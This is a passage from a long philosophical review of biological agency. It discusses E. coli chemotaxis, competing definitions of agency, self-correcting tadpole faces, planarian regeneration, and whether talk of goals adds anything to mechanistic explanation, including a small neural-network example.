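If f is the logarithm of the concentration, both the procedure and the bacterium drift upward in proportion to the slope while chance spreads them out. We might not be able to tell them apart by the average path of many cells in a shallow gradient. But the procedure starts each step with the slope at its current position, while the bacterium has no access to the slope and has to swim, remember the earlier concentration, and compare it with the new one. The bacterium's chemical memory meets Watson's requirement of an internal variable that holds information about the landscape. Both can wander off a small peak and find a higher one, but Watson doesn't count escapes that happen by chance.

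### Three conditions for agency

Abel and colleagues examined the definition that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde gave in *Defining Agency*. Its three main conditions are that an agent is an individual, is an active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulates that interaction by its own norms.

The first condition is meant to ensure that we don't have to draw the agent's boundary ourselves. A gas has only the boundary its container gives it, but a cell is a network of processes that makes its own membrane. Each process depends on at least one other and sustains at least one other, so each would run down alone. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent needed an observer to separate it from its surroundings, that observer would need another, and so on without end.

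For the second condition, Barandiaran and colleagues reject two tests. The first is whether the system supplies the energy. This would exclude a gliding bird, as Rosenblueth and colleagues did, but Barandiaran and colleagues count gliding as an action because the bird steers with tiny movements. The second is whether statistics show that the system influences its surroundings more than they influence it. But a person who dives off a cliff and one who falls move almost identically after the first instant, so statistics would barely distinguish them. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that the system sometimes changes the terms of its interaction with its surroundings, as the diver does by jumping. A bacterium does this when its motors change direction.

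The third condition excludes movements that come from the system but serve no norm. Their table of verdicts shows how the conditions work together.

| Case | Individual | Active source | Norm of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell exchanging substances by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits it | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
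| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Swimming towards something inedible

The last row is narrower than it looks. In the mechanism described so far, receptors steer the cell, and metabolism, the chemistry by which it feeds and rebuilds itself, doesn't directly affect the steering. *E. coli* also climbs gradients of methylaspartate, a relative of aspartate that fits the same receptor but can't nourish the cell, much as the thermostat kept switching on a cooler in a cold room. Endres uses measurements of this behaviour to compare models of drift.

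In other models, the tumbling rate depends on a product of metabolism, such as the cell's store of chemical energy. The cell tumbles less as this store grows, so its runs get longer when it swims into richer water. Simulated cells with even a very simple metabolism can find food this way. They ignore methylaspartate, can swim towards a food for which they have no receptor, and leave water that contains a poison that blocks their metabolism. They respond with a delay, because they must take in and process food before their swimming can change.

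Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that an agent's regulation must come from the whole system. A part that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever state the agent is in, acts on the agent like an outside constraint. The chemotaxis circuit is close to being such a part, because its baseline depends on the amounts of two enzymes and not directly on whether the cell is hungry. Barandiaran and colleagues call the bacterium's sensing system specialised but "metabolically modulated", and metabolism does at least build its proteins and supply its phosphate. How fully *E. coli* meets their definition would then depend on how strongly hunger changes its steering, which experiments would have to measure.

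Some oil droplets in soapy water also move along chemical gradients. The gradient lowers the surface tension on one side of the droplet, so liquid along its surface flows towards the side with the higher tension and pushes the droplet the other way. Such a droplet has no memory or receptors, but it may reach the source more directly than a bacterium would, so a purely behavioural measure of agency could rate it more highly.

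A droplet that the gradient simply pushes along fails the first two conditions, because its processes don't make the oil or the soap and it doesn't change how it interacts with the water. Droplets that carry their own fuel are harder to exclude. In some, a chemical in the oil reacts with the water to make new soap at the surface. The uneven soap drives a flow that moves the droplet into fresh water, which keeps the reaction going, so the reaction and the flow sustain each other with the help of the movement. That comes close to what Barandiaran and colleagues' formal definition requires. They could reply that the droplet never changes the terms of its interaction, or that its network is too small to count as an individual. The first reply seems better, but it makes agency depend largely on the cell's ability to switch between two ways of moving, and less on self-maintenance.

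The philosopher Fermín Fulda also counts bacteria as agents, but he starts from what they can do in their surroundings. He argues that agency can't require thought, because bacteria adjust too flexibly to be mere automata yet lack the open-ended responsiveness of thinking creatures. He therefore defines agency as the capacity of a goal-directed system to favour some responses in its repertoire over others, according to the opportunities or threats in its surroundings. *E. coli* has two responses, and favours running when food is increasing. This definition places the bacterium above the drifting droplet, which has no responses to choose between. Unless we already know which goals are a system's own, the definition helps less with the thermostat, which also favours one of two responses according to conditions.

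### Does staying alive supply a norm?

Autonomy theory offers an answer to that question. In Virenque and Mossio's version, which Moss examines in a 2024 critical review, the parts of an organism decay and its other parts have to keep replacing them. They call this organisational closure. Replacing parts takes energy, which the organism must keep getting by interacting with its surroundings. Agency, on this account, is the set of capacities by which the organism governs those interactions to keep itself in existence. The norm is continued existence, and no designer or observer has to supply it.

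Self-maintenance is more than persistence. A stone persists without doing anything, whereas a cell would soon fall apart if its parts stopped working. Self-maintenance also provides a standard for calling some behaviour a mistake, which the mechanism alone doesn't. The same reactions take place whether a cell swims towards aspartate or methylaspartate, but by this standard swimming towards methylaspartate is a mistake, because it doesn't help to feed the cell.

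It is less clear that the account explains why the cell *ought* to continue. A flame also keeps going by drawing in fuel and air, and goes out without them. Autonomy theorists reply that a flame, unlike a cell, doesn't build or repair the structures that keep it burning. That difference is real, but it concerns how a thing persists. Someone who doubts that going out is a failure for the flame can grant everything about closure and still ask why falling apart is a failure for the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that the cell's organisation creates something the cell must do in order to continue. This means that the cell must find food if it is to go on existing, but it takes a further argument to show that the cell must find food without that condition.

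The norm of self-maintenance can also give odd results. Some strains of *E. coli* attack rivals by making a toxin and then bursting, which kills the cell but benefits relatives that are immune. This is a failure by that norm, but it can be a success by one based on natural selection. Swimming towards food is a success by both norms, so chemotaxis alone can't show which is right.

Moss also criticises how autonomy theory treats change. If an organism's purpose is to maintain its organisation, it seems the organism shouldn't change it. But Virenque and Mossio say that organisms adapt by shifting to new forms of organisation while preserving a more fundamental identity. Moss objects that this settles the matter by "etymological fiat". "Autonomy" comes from the Greek for giving oneself a law, and the word's origin can't explain how a system that maintains itself also transforms itself.

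The bacterium's methyl groups shift its response to attractant by a factor of thousands, while the reactions that add and remove them stay the same. One part of the organisation therefore adjusts another. This answers Moss's question for small changes, but not for changes that also alter the part doing the adjusting. Moss also asks whether closure is an established scientific principle. The tradition descends from Immanuel Kant, who thought that we can't help judging organisms to be purposive and should use that judgement to guide research, but that it explains nothing by itself. Virenque and Mossio treat closure as a natural fact and say that they take its scientific standing for granted.

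Barandiaran and colleagues' version of autonomy theory doesn't exclude artefacts by definition. They say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they allow networks of habits or patterns of brain activity to count as autonomous. *A Matter of Time* likewise accepts that a synthetic, non-living system could be an agent if it remade its own working structures. The thermostat doesn't qualify as an agent because a factory made it and a technician repairs it. But the same reasoning excludes a robot that explores, learns and plans for years while people replace its parts, and it may count a droplet that does none of this as an agent. Anyone who thinks the robot has the stronger claim to agency will suspect that the theory measures how closely something resembles an organism.

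### A guiding field and control from within

In Babcock and McShea's field theory, by contrast, a goal-directed thing moves inside something larger that guides it. A dung beetle walks away from the dung pile in a straight line by following patterns of polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles lost their way. The beetle needs its brain, but the brain doesn't contain the information about which way to go. Likewise, the bacterium's receptors and enzymes are the same in every gradient, and only the gradient determines which direction leads to food. Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is also goal-directed, though minimally, because a gravitational field guides it.

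Agency also requires the guiding structure to lie inside the system, along with the part it guides. A swimmer carried away from shore by a current isn't acting, but one who swims out to escape noisy children is, because the wish for quiet guides the muscles. A rock has no inner level that guides another. A bacterium has a few such levels, since it controls its flagella, and so does a hurricane, whose rotating winds shape the eye within them. Babcock and McShea grant the hurricane some agency too.

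Their most surprising conclusion is that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one. The gradient partly controls a cell inside it, whereas a cell outside is driven only by its own structures, even though it wanders aimlessly and may starve. They expect autonomy theorists to say the reverse, because wandering does nothing to maintain the cell. They accept their result and think that organisms benefit from giving up some agency to their surroundings.

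Babcock and McShea's own account of control makes this hard to accept. They say one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up in the second. Someone who throws dice determines how they land but doesn't control it. Similarly, a tumbling bacterium's flagella determine its next direction, but nothing inside the cell controls which direction that is. The cell does control when it tumbles, but without a gradient the timing reflects little more than random fluctuations in its signalling. Inside a gradient, the memory in its methyl groups changes the timing according to where the cell has been. Babcock and McShea could answer that the link from CheA to the motors is equally reliable in both cases, and that the gradient only adds an outside influence. If so, the wandering cell is freer from outside influence but has no more control over itself.

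### Acting before the food runs out

*A Matter of Time* argues that self-maintenance is necessary but not sufficient for the agency of organisms, because an agent must also anticipate. A system could rebuild the structures it depends on and still only recover from disturbances after they happen. An agent must itself produce and maintain the structure that lets it act before a disturbance. A device with ordinary feedback control doesn't meet this condition, because someone else has fixed what it senses, what it can change and what counts as success.

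*E. coli* meets this requirement in a modest way. When the attractant concentration begins to fall, the cell tumbles sooner, long before it is short of food, so the trend over the last few seconds serves as a forecast. The cell resembles Conant and Ashby's cow, whose skin detects cold air before its brain has cooled. It also builds its own sensors and motors, and its methyl groups keep adjusting how the sensors affect the motors. *A Matter of Time* seems to require only this kind of adjustment, within an existing repertoire, for agency. It treats the ability to create new sensors or new kinds of action as a further stage, open-endedness.

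If following a trend counts as anticipation, however, a thermostat that reacted to how fast the room was cooling would anticipate too. Only the fact that it doesn't build itself would keep it from being an agent, so agency would depend mostly on self-maintenance. If anticipation means comparing possible futures, as Beni and Friston require, *E. coli* doesn't have it. The steering models fit different requirements for agency. A cell that steers by its energy store better fits Barandiaran and colleagues' demand for norms, because it responds to what actually nourishes it, but it responds only once its supply has changed. A cell that steers by receptors better fits the demand for anticipation, because it responds earlier, but it can also be drawn to methylaspartate, which doesn't nourish it.

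Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as an agent because it maintains itself partly by regulating how it interacts with its surroundings, though the case is clearest if its metabolism helps to steer it. Virenque and Mossio count it for much the same reason, and Fulda because it favours the response that suits its conditions. Babcock and McShea give it a small amount of agency, and more when there is no food to follow. *A Matter of Time* doesn't discuss whether *E. coli* is an agent, but its criteria seem to include the cell if following a trend counts as anticipation. Beni and Friston would exclude it because it doesn't plan. Kenton and colleagues' test would also exclude it, unless we include the evolution that produced it, because the cell keeps climbing when the attractant no longer feeds it. We can predict how the cell will drift in any of these gradients from its receptors,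 enzymes and motors alone. Calling it an agent in the autonomy theorists' sense adds a standard by which a climb succeeds or fails. Whether that standard belongs to the cell depends on the argument that staying alive gives it a norm, which is still unfinished.

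## Tissue that rebuilds itself, and what talk of goals adds to a mechanism

A bacterium rebuilds its own molecules, but the cells of an animal can also rebuild something that none of them has alone, such as the shape of a face. Biologists know much less about how this works than about how *E. coli* swims. Some think the best way to find out more is to treat tissue as if it pursued a goal. Others think that talk of goals adds nothing to the explanation.

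### Faces that correct themselves

When a tadpole of the clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* turns into a frog, the organs of its face move to new positions. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin describes malformed tadpoles whose organs took unusual paths, travelled as far as they needed to, and formed a normal frog face. The simplest mechanism, which would move each organ by a fixed amount, could not produce this result. For example, if an eye that normally travels 3 millimetres started 5 millimetres from its place in the adult face, it would stop 2 millimetres short. The movement must therefore depend in some way on where the organs are, much as a thermostat's switching depends on the temperature.

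Tadpoles can also repair their faces before this transformation begins. Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues found in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* that the tadpoles improve faces deformed in many ways. The repair doesn't depend on thyroid hormone, which normally controls the change from tadpole to frog.

But some deformities remain. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) kept embryos in one of two drugs, thioridazine or ivermectin, during early development, then moved them to clean water. They measured the tadpoles' faces when feeding began and again a few stages later. In the table, "normal" means not significantly different from untreated tadpoles.

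| Feature | After thioridazine | After ivermectin |
|---|---|---|
| Eye shape | Abnormal, then normal | Normal, then abnormal |
| Angle of the mouth | Abnormal, then normal | Abnormal, then worse |
| Angle of the ceratohyal, a large face cartilage | Abnormal, then normal | Abnormal, then worse |
| Spread of the two main jaw cartilages | Abnormal, then closer to normal | Abnormal, then worse |

The repair was therefore incomplete even after thioridazine. In the tadpoles that recovered, genes for two tissue-remodeling enzymes were slightly more active, and so was a gene that regulates them. The facial nerves also looked different in the two groups, so Jones and colleagues suspect the nervous system takes part. Biologists still don't know how the tissue detects that something is out of place.

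The ivermectin tadpoles are a harder case for attributing a goal to the tissue. The drug may have damaged the means of repair and left the goal intact, or it may have changed the goal, so that the cells now build towards a narrow jaw. Both descriptions fit the results, and so does the simpler one that the tissue can correct some errors and not others. An experimenter could test for a changed goal by disturbing the narrow jaws again in several different ways. If they returned to the same narrow shape each time, that would be evidence that the goal had changed. If they ended up with different shapes, the tissue would seem to have lost its ability to correct itself. Without such a test, attributing a goal to the tissue would only redescribe the results.

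### Eyes in the wrong place

Pumps and channels maintain a voltage across every cell's outer membrane by keeping different amounts of charged particles on the two sides. *Transmembrane voltage potential controls embryonic eye patterning in Xenopus laevis* (Pai et al., 2012) shows that this voltage helps determine where a frog embryo grows its eyes. Before the eyes form, a cluster of cells near the front of the embryo becomes unusually negative inside. When the experimenters made cells of this lineage less negative, the eyes came out malformed. When they gave other cells a voltage in the range typical of eyes, some embryos grew eyes in the gut or on the tail.

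Part of the mechanism is known. The voltage acts through calcium channels on the genes that mark out the region of the future eye. *Mind Everywhere*, the two-part article by Levin and David Resnik, emphasizes that the experimenters didn't have to control those genes one by one, or direct any cell to become part of a lens. A simple signal was enough, because the tissue could already build an eye. In the article's other example, a 24-hour treatment led a vertebrate to regrow a leg over a year and a half.

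A small cause can have a large effect without any goal, however, as when a skier starts an avalanche with one step. An orderly effect, such as an eye, doesn't establish a goal either, since lifting the lid of a music box also produces an orderly tune. If one of the music box's teeth breaks, it plays on with a note missing, whereas a system with a goal should make up for the loss in some other way. Levin and Resnik accept this, holding that complexity alone proves nothing and that only experiments that disturb a system can reveal such abilities. The misplaced eyes show that many tissues can build an eye, but the tadpole faces are better evidence that tissue can correct its course.

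The misplaced eyes also raise the question of whose goal is at stake. The cells succeeded if their goal was to build an eye, but failed if it was to build a working tadpole, because an eye in the gut does not help a tadpole. The mechanism does not determine which standard applies.

### Flatworms with new heads

Planarian flatworms can regrow most of their bodies, including their heads. In water containing barium chloride, which blocks the channels that let potassium through cell membranes, their heads fall apart. Most of the worms then grow new heads that tolerate the barium. Levin and Resnik regard this as problem-solving, because the worms have never met barium before and their cells have to find a handful of useful genes among tens of thousands.

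Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, asked whether different worms adapt to barium in different ways. They put 50 worms in separate dishes of barium solution and 35 in separate dishes of spring water. After 23 days, they measured gene activity in 12 barium worms that had grown new heads and 6 spring-water worms that had stayed whole. Of 39,721 genes, 69 were more active in the barium worms and 63 were less active, about one gene in 300 overall. Some of the spring-water worms had split in two, and their tails had grown into complete worms. These regrown worms differed from the whole ones in the activity of 1,853 genes, fourteen times as many, although they had never been in barium.

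The 12 barium worms varied more among themselves than worms grown from tails, but not significantly more than whole, untreated worms. They seem to have reached broadly the same solution, with hints of a variant. Worms in groups of 30 also reached much the same solution as worms on their own.

Kapsetaki and colleagues sampled only worms that had fully regrown their heads, and some others died, so this result doesn't show how the survivors adapted. A search through many possible responses would produce it, but so would ordinary feedback. Cells that lose their electrical balance might make more pumps and channels whatever the cause, just as a thermostat turns on the boiler whether frost or an open window has cooled the room. The worms would then be responding to a familiar imbalance, even though barium was new to them. Several of the genes that became more active do control the flow of charged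 particles. We could test these explanations by upsetting the same balance with a different poison to see whether the same genes respond, and by sampling worms throughout their recovery to see whether they try out responses and drop them.

Another experiment with planarians makes a stronger case for a stored goal. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a review, reports that some cut worms grow a head at each end when experimenters use a drug to briefly block their gap junctions, the channels that connect neighbouring cells. These worms grow two heads again when they are cut in plain water long after the drug has gone, whereas an ordinary worm in the same water grows one.

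The drug seems to have changed a setting, like turning a thermostat's dial, and not merely disrupted one round of growth. The worms regrow two heads after losing them, whereas a light switch stays where we leave it but doesn't return to its position when someone moves it. In landscape terms, the tissue has at least two attractors, and the drug moved it from the basin of one to the basin of the other.

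### Goals as hypotheses about control

According to Levin and Resnik, a system has a goal whenever the methods we use on goal-seeking systems work well on it. Saying that a system has a goal is therefore a testable claim about how best to predict and control it. They don't want to attribute goals wherever possible, and they accept that natural selection alone can explain many adaptations.

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) arranges systems on a scale according to how we can change their behaviour. To change what a mechanical clock does, we have to alter its parts, so we need to know how they work. To make a room warmer, we only need to know how to set the thermostat. We can train a dog with rewards without knowing how its brain stores the lesson, and we can change a person's behaviour with a good argument. Levin holds that we have to find a system's place on this scale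 by experiment. We could otherwise place it too high, as when we credit a thermostat with hopes and dreams, or too low, and try to control details that the system could manage itself.

Levin and Resnik expect a chemical mechanism to underlie every goal, in people as much as in tissue. This gives them a good answer to the objection that cells are only following the laws of chemistry. The brain follows those laws too, so if the objection ruled out goals in tissue, it would also rule them out in people. But this answer isn't evidence that tissue has goals.

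They also compare someone who wants to explain tissue only through the electrical connections between its cells to someone who denies that computer programs exist and insists on calculating the movements of electrons. The comparison shows that we need descriptions above the level of physics, but not that these descriptions have to mention goals. Dennett's design stance lies between physics and goals, since a programmer can follow a program step by step without thinking about either electrons or desires. A circuit diagram of the feedback between cells would let us follow tissue in the same way.

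### The case for feedback and natural selection

DiFrisco and Gawne defend such an intermediate account in *Biological agency*. They argue that complex feedback mechanisms, produced by natural selection and working at several scales, better explain the phenomena that others attribute to agency. They also find no empirical evidence that thinking in terms of agency can advance experiments in the life sciences.

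On such an account, the behaviour that people call goal-directed is what needs explaining. Saying that a tadpole's eye reached its proper place because the tissue was aiming for a normal face tells us little more than that the eye tends to get there. We could explain that tendency by describing what the cells sense, how they respond and how their response reduces the error. Natural selection would explain why tadpoles have this mechanism. Their ancestors were never exposed to thioridazine, but they must often have developed with small defects, and those that could correct them would have left more offspring.

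Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Levin and Resnik. DiFrisco and Gawne object to the claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, but Levin and Resnik don't say that mechanisms can't explain it. They do say that non-mentalistic approaches can't adequately explain the experiments, but mostly because those approaches wouldn't have led anyone to do them. The remaining dispute is whether talk of goals helps research.

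Levin and Resnik's best reply rests on laboratory results. Biologists knew a great deal about the genes and proteins involved, but that knowledge did not lead them to the misplaced eyes or the barium-resistant heads. Researchers found these by looking for stored goals and problem-solving. A molecular account is easy to give once someone has made the discovery, but a good approach should also suggest what to try next.

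DiFrisco and Gawne could answer that the source of an idea is not evidence for it. A chemist may get the structure of a molecule from a dream, but other chemists will believe it because of the measurements. Pai and colleagues describe voltage as a biophysical signal for eye formation, which is a mechanistic hypothesis. A biologist who had never thought about goals could have proposed it, tested it in the same way and produced the same eyes. A few successful experiments from one research programme can't show whether anyone would have done so. Levin and Resnik themselves say that it takes decades to see whether an approach is fruitful.

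Predictions made in advance would be better evidence, as long as they compete with those of a serious rival explanation. The idea that tissue aims for a normal face predicts the tadpole results much better than the idea that each organ moves a fixed distance. But a feedback model also predicts that a misplaced eye will travel further, so the results don't favour goals over feedback. An experiment would do that only if it found something that people expect when they think in terms of goals but not from the best available circuit diagram. A response that used a different mechanism when the usual one was unavailable would be a good candidate.

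When experimenters make newt cells unusually large, the kidney tubules still come out the right size, because fewer cells go into each one. If the cells are so large that several won't fit around the tubule, a single cell bends around itself to form the wall. This bending relies on the cell's internal skeleton, whereas the usual method relies on communication between cells. Someone who thinks of the tubule as the goal might expect the tissue to find another way to form it, but a model that covered only communication between cells would not predict this. If a larger model included both methods and what switches the tissue from one to the other, referring to the goal would add no further predictions.

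### Having a goal and being worth describing by one

Bourrat and Barron think much of the confusion comes from conflating whether a system is a candidate for having goals with whether it is useful to explain the system in terms of goals.

For the first question, Bourrat and Barron apply their test of moving something to a different place within its normal surroundings. Most tissues fail. A skin graft dies unless it gets a good blood supply in its new place, though very small grafts depend on this less, and planarian tissue tolerates rearrangement unusually well. Bourrat and Barron argue that miniature organs grown in a dish also fail, even though they live outside any body, because the laboratory is then their normal surroundings and the organs would not survive in a random spot there.

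To answer the second question, they distinguish algorithmic explanations, which go through a process step by step, from teleonomic ones, which mention a goal. The two questions are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | Algorithmic explanation | Teleonomic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Not a candidate for having goals | The reactions of a standard biochemical pathway | A gene has the goal of making copies of itself |
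| A candidate for having goals | The mechanism by which a bacterium regulates its genes | A cheetah hunts in order to get food |

The gene and the heart both show that a goal can be useful in an explanation even if nothing has it. A full algorithmic account of the heart would fill a book, covering the flow of blood through elastic vessels, the chemistry of muscle and the workings of nerves. But "the heart is for pumping blood" is often all we need, and it can also suggest what to investigate.

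Such shorthand has drawbacks. It may fail outside the conditions it was made for, as talk of the heart's purpose does once the heart is out of the body. People may forget it is shorthand and start to believe in the goal. It can also misdirect research. Biologists once thought that worker bees exist to serve their queen, and so missed how much the workers collectively control her. In the 1960s, others explained behaviour as for the good of the species, and critics showed that they had overlooked the interests of individuals.

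Levin and Resnik can't accept the separation as it stands. If a system has a goal whenever goal-based methods work well on it, then useful explanations are the evidence that it has one, and the two rows of the table are no longer distinct. Population geneticists have had great success by treating genes as if they were trying to multiply, so it becomes hard to say what would be wrong with believing that genes literally have that goal.

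But the relocation test has a problem too. It measures whether something can keep itself alive, while the tadpole experiments test whether tissue can restore a shape. Facial tissue may correct a misplaced jaw and still die if a surgeon moves it to the tail. Bourrat and Barron would attribute any goal to the whole tadpole, and warn against crediting a part with something that belongs only to the whole. That is reasonable if survival and reproduction are the only goals we care about, and they say they consider no others. Someone interested in how a face reaches its shape could fairly use a different test.

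### How a network works and why it works that way

Watson accepts that a system's parts can explain how it works, but argues that they may not explain why it is organised this way rather than another. His example is a small neural network that computes exclusive-or, outputting 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and outputs 1 if the total is high enough. A single unit can't compute exclusive-or, but two "hidden" units that feed into an output unit can. In one arrangement, the hidden units compute "B but not A" and "A but not B", and the output unit gives 1 if either hidden unit does. In another, they compute "A or B" and "not both", and the output unit gives 1 only if both hidden units do.

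| A | B | B but not A | A but not B | A or B | Not both | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A single unit can compute eight functions that depend on both inputs. Watson points out that either hidden unit can compute any of the eight, as long as the other complements it. Each function gives one row of the truth table a different output from the other three. For example, "B but not A" singles out the row where A is 0 and B is 1, so its partner must single out the row where A is 1 and B is 0, either by giving 1 there and 0 elsewhere or the reverse. So 16 of the 64 ways to assign roles to the two units work. If we know only that the network computes exclusive-or, a unit could have any of the eight roles, but knowing what its partner does narrows these to two.

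The choice matters when the network receives inputs it wasn't trained on, such as values between 0 and 1. One version of "A or B, but not both" gives 1 when A + B is between 0.5 and 1.5. One version of "B but not A, or A but not B" gives 1 when A and B differ by more than 0.5. The two versions agree on all four rows of the table. But if both inputs are 0.5, their sum is 1 and their difference is 0, so the first version gives 1 and the second gives 0. The training examples don't favour either answer.

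Watson concludes that we can't explain what the network learned by explaining what each unit learned separately. If one unit drifts towards "B but not A", this pushes the other towards "A but not B", which reinforces the first. He thinks the same is true of genes. A gene that makes the retina more sensitive to light may help an animal that lives above ground and handicap one that lives below it, and the rest of the animal helps to determine where it lives. In his view, the organisation belongs to the history of the whole system.

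An obvious reply is that this history is mechanistic too. If we start the same network with the same weights, give it the same examples in the same order and update it by the same rule, it will end up with the same organisation every time. Watson himself says that the outcome depends sensitively on the starting conditions, but he adds that the initial differences between the weights account for very little of the final ones. An even simpler system shows how both can be true. Let u and v stand for two units that have to take opposite roles, and let the error be

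(uv + 1)²

The error is zero when, for example, one number is 1 and the other is −1. If gradient descent takes small steps from u = 0.1 and v = 0, u ends up near 1 and v near −1. If u starts at −0.1 instead, the signs are reversed. The starting values barely affect the final sizes of the numbers, but they determine which unit takes which role.

The example supports Watson against anyone who would explain u without v, since the change in each depends on the other at every step. But it gives no reason to look beyond the mechanism, because mechanistic explanations have always included how the parts are organised and affect one another. An account that follows u and v together is therefore still mechanistic. Watson would probably agree, because he assumes from the start that such an account exists. His argument counts against explaining an organism gene by gene, and against the idea that its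 present workings are enough to explain its organisation.

The two-headed flatworms illustrate the second point. We might be able to predict from a complete description of a worm's cells today that it will grow two heads when cut. But to explain why it differs from a neighbour with the same genes in the same water, we have to mention that someone blocked its gap junctions months ago.

### Wholes as causes, and goals that cause nothing

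Some philosophers and biologists think that even a full history of the parts leaves something out. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, a thesis supervised by the geneticist Kevin Mitchell, argues that agents as wholes cause their own actions. Potter uses thermodynamics and systems biology to set out eight criteria that together describe a system with this power and require nothing mysterious.

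One argument is that what an animal does depends mainly on what a signal means to it, and that the same meaning can take different physical forms in its brain from one moment to the next. If any of those forms would have led to the same action, the particular form that occurred seems to be the wrong thing to call the cause. This resembles Dennett's example of a stockbroker, whose order to buy shares would have had the same effect if he had moved his fingers differently. The argument is compatible with a complete mechanistic explanation, since each form still produces the action through the nerves.

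Potter goes further, arguing that an agent can really do more than one thing in the same situation and that physics doesn't fix in advance which it will do. The agent's deliberation controls the result, so it isn't mere luck. This view is incompatible with a complete mechanism in which every state determines the next. It could be compatible with a mechanism that includes chance, but it would then need an explanation of how deliberation turns chance into control. Babcock and McShea don't face this difficulty, because they think agency can exist even in a deterministic world.

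Potter nevertheless concludes that the evidence doesn't support the literal claim that developing organisms actively and purposively control their own development. One can therefore believe that animals cause their own actions without believing that an embryo purposefully shapes its own face.

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, takes the opposite view, that goals explain behavior without causing it. A cheetah turns left because its muscles pull it left, and the muscles' action has a complete causal explanation. But we can also explain the turn by saying that the cheetah was chasing a gazelle that had gone left. The goal explains the turn because the cheetah had to turn left to catch the gazelle.

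To show that this is more than a way of speaking, Fulda considers what would have happened under other conditions. If the gazelle had gone right, the cheetah would have too. If the cheetah had been fleeing instead of hunting, it would have acted differently. Experimenters can check such claims by changing either the circumstances or the goal while keeping the other fixed. The tadpoles fit the pattern, because an eye that starts further away travels further. The flatworms also fit, if we accept that blocking their gap junctions changed their goal. The ivermectin tadpoles don't fit, unless we say that something interfered.

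However, a good enough mechanistic model would also predict how far the eye travels from any starting point, without including a goal. Fulda grants that agency would be superfluous if lower-level causes could explain everything about agents. But he argues that very different mechanisms can share a pattern. An amoeba hunting other single-celled creatures has no legs or brain, but its pursuit has the same structure as the cheetah's, and separate models of the two would not show what they have in common. Similarly, two different mechanisms within a single animal, the newt, lead to the same kidney tubule.

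The defence works if we want to explain what the mechanisms share, but it also applies to thermostats, since a gas boiler and an electric heater use different mechanisms to reach the same temperature. Fulda excludes thermostats because their designers gave them their goals, whereas organisms have goals of their own. His account therefore depends on explaining what makes a goal a system's own, and he looks for that in autonomy, the way an organism's parts maintain one another.

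### Which accounts need more than a mechanism

DiFrisco and Gawne need only mechanisms and their evolution. Levin and Resnik also accept a complete mechanism, and add a claim about which description is most useful to us. Watson also requires the mechanism to include the history of the whole. Bourrat and Barron accept what they call weak teleology, in which physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything that a goal explains. They reject strong teleology, in which only the goal could provide the explanation, as no part of biology.

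Fulda accepts that every movement has a physical cause, so his view doesn't require an extra force or a gap in the mechanism. But he denies that even a complete list of causes would explain everything worth explaining. Potter's view that whole agents are causes is compatible with a complete mechanism, but his view of choice requires that the past leave more than one action open. DiFrisco and Gawne attack the claim that no physiological or developmental mechanism could explain agency. If it were true, agency would require something that no mechanism can provide. None of the experiments on tadpoles, eyes or flatworms supports this claim. In each of them, researchers have either found part of a mechanism or have a good idea of where to look.

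Levin and Resnik count self-repairing tissue as an agent because it reaches the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances. Fulda's criteria also seem to include it, since he regards development as one place where agency appears. Bourrat and Barron count the tadpole and the flatworm as candidates, but usually not the tissues inside them. Potter limits agency to what organisms do and excludes how they develop. Under Watson's measure, the tissue would count as an agent only if its organisation served the goals of its own cells, which none of these experiments tested. Calling tissue an agent does not yet lead to any prediction that a good model of its feedback would miss. For now, it is mainly useful in the many cases where nobody has such a model, because it gives experimenters a reason to look for a stored setting and try to change it.

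## Whether to start from the simplest systems or from full agents

Biologists who look for a stored goal in a flatworm apply an idea that fits people to a much simpler organism. Watson instead starts with systems that hardly anyone would call agents and adds as little as possible. Other researchers start with a person making a decision, or with a perfectly rational agent that could never exist, and ask what a more realistic agent would lack.

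### The case for starting low

A theory of agency that begins with a ball or a thermostat is clearly compatible with mechanism, because we know how these systems work before we ask whether they are agents. We can also read all the code of a sorting program, so if a definition counts the list being sorted as an agent, we can see which feature satisfied the definition. A theory that starts from people has to assume that someone will eventually find the mechanism of deliberation.

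Simple systems also make it easier to find mistakes. Four numbers were enough to test whether a sorting procedure delays gratification, but nobody could run such a test on a person's decision to change jobs. Some supporters of starting with simple systems also argue that physics follows mathematical laws more cleanly than anything else we study. They hope that a concept of agency built from physics would apply to every agent, including ones far more capable than people. But the free energy principle shows the risk of seeking such a general concept, since it applies to so much partly because it assumes so little.

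Another argument is that people differ only in degree from amoebas, single cells that crawl and hunt. On this view, saying that only humans are real agents is close to saying that only humans have souls. The comparison is unfair to people who believe in a threshold, because a long series of small evolutionary changes could end in a new ability, just as water that warms one degree at a time still boils at 100 °C.

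Supporters of starting from the simplest systems also distrust introspection. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived, whether or not they understood their own minds, so the feeling of free will could be misleading. People who start by defining agency for amoebas are not tempted to include that feeling in the definition.

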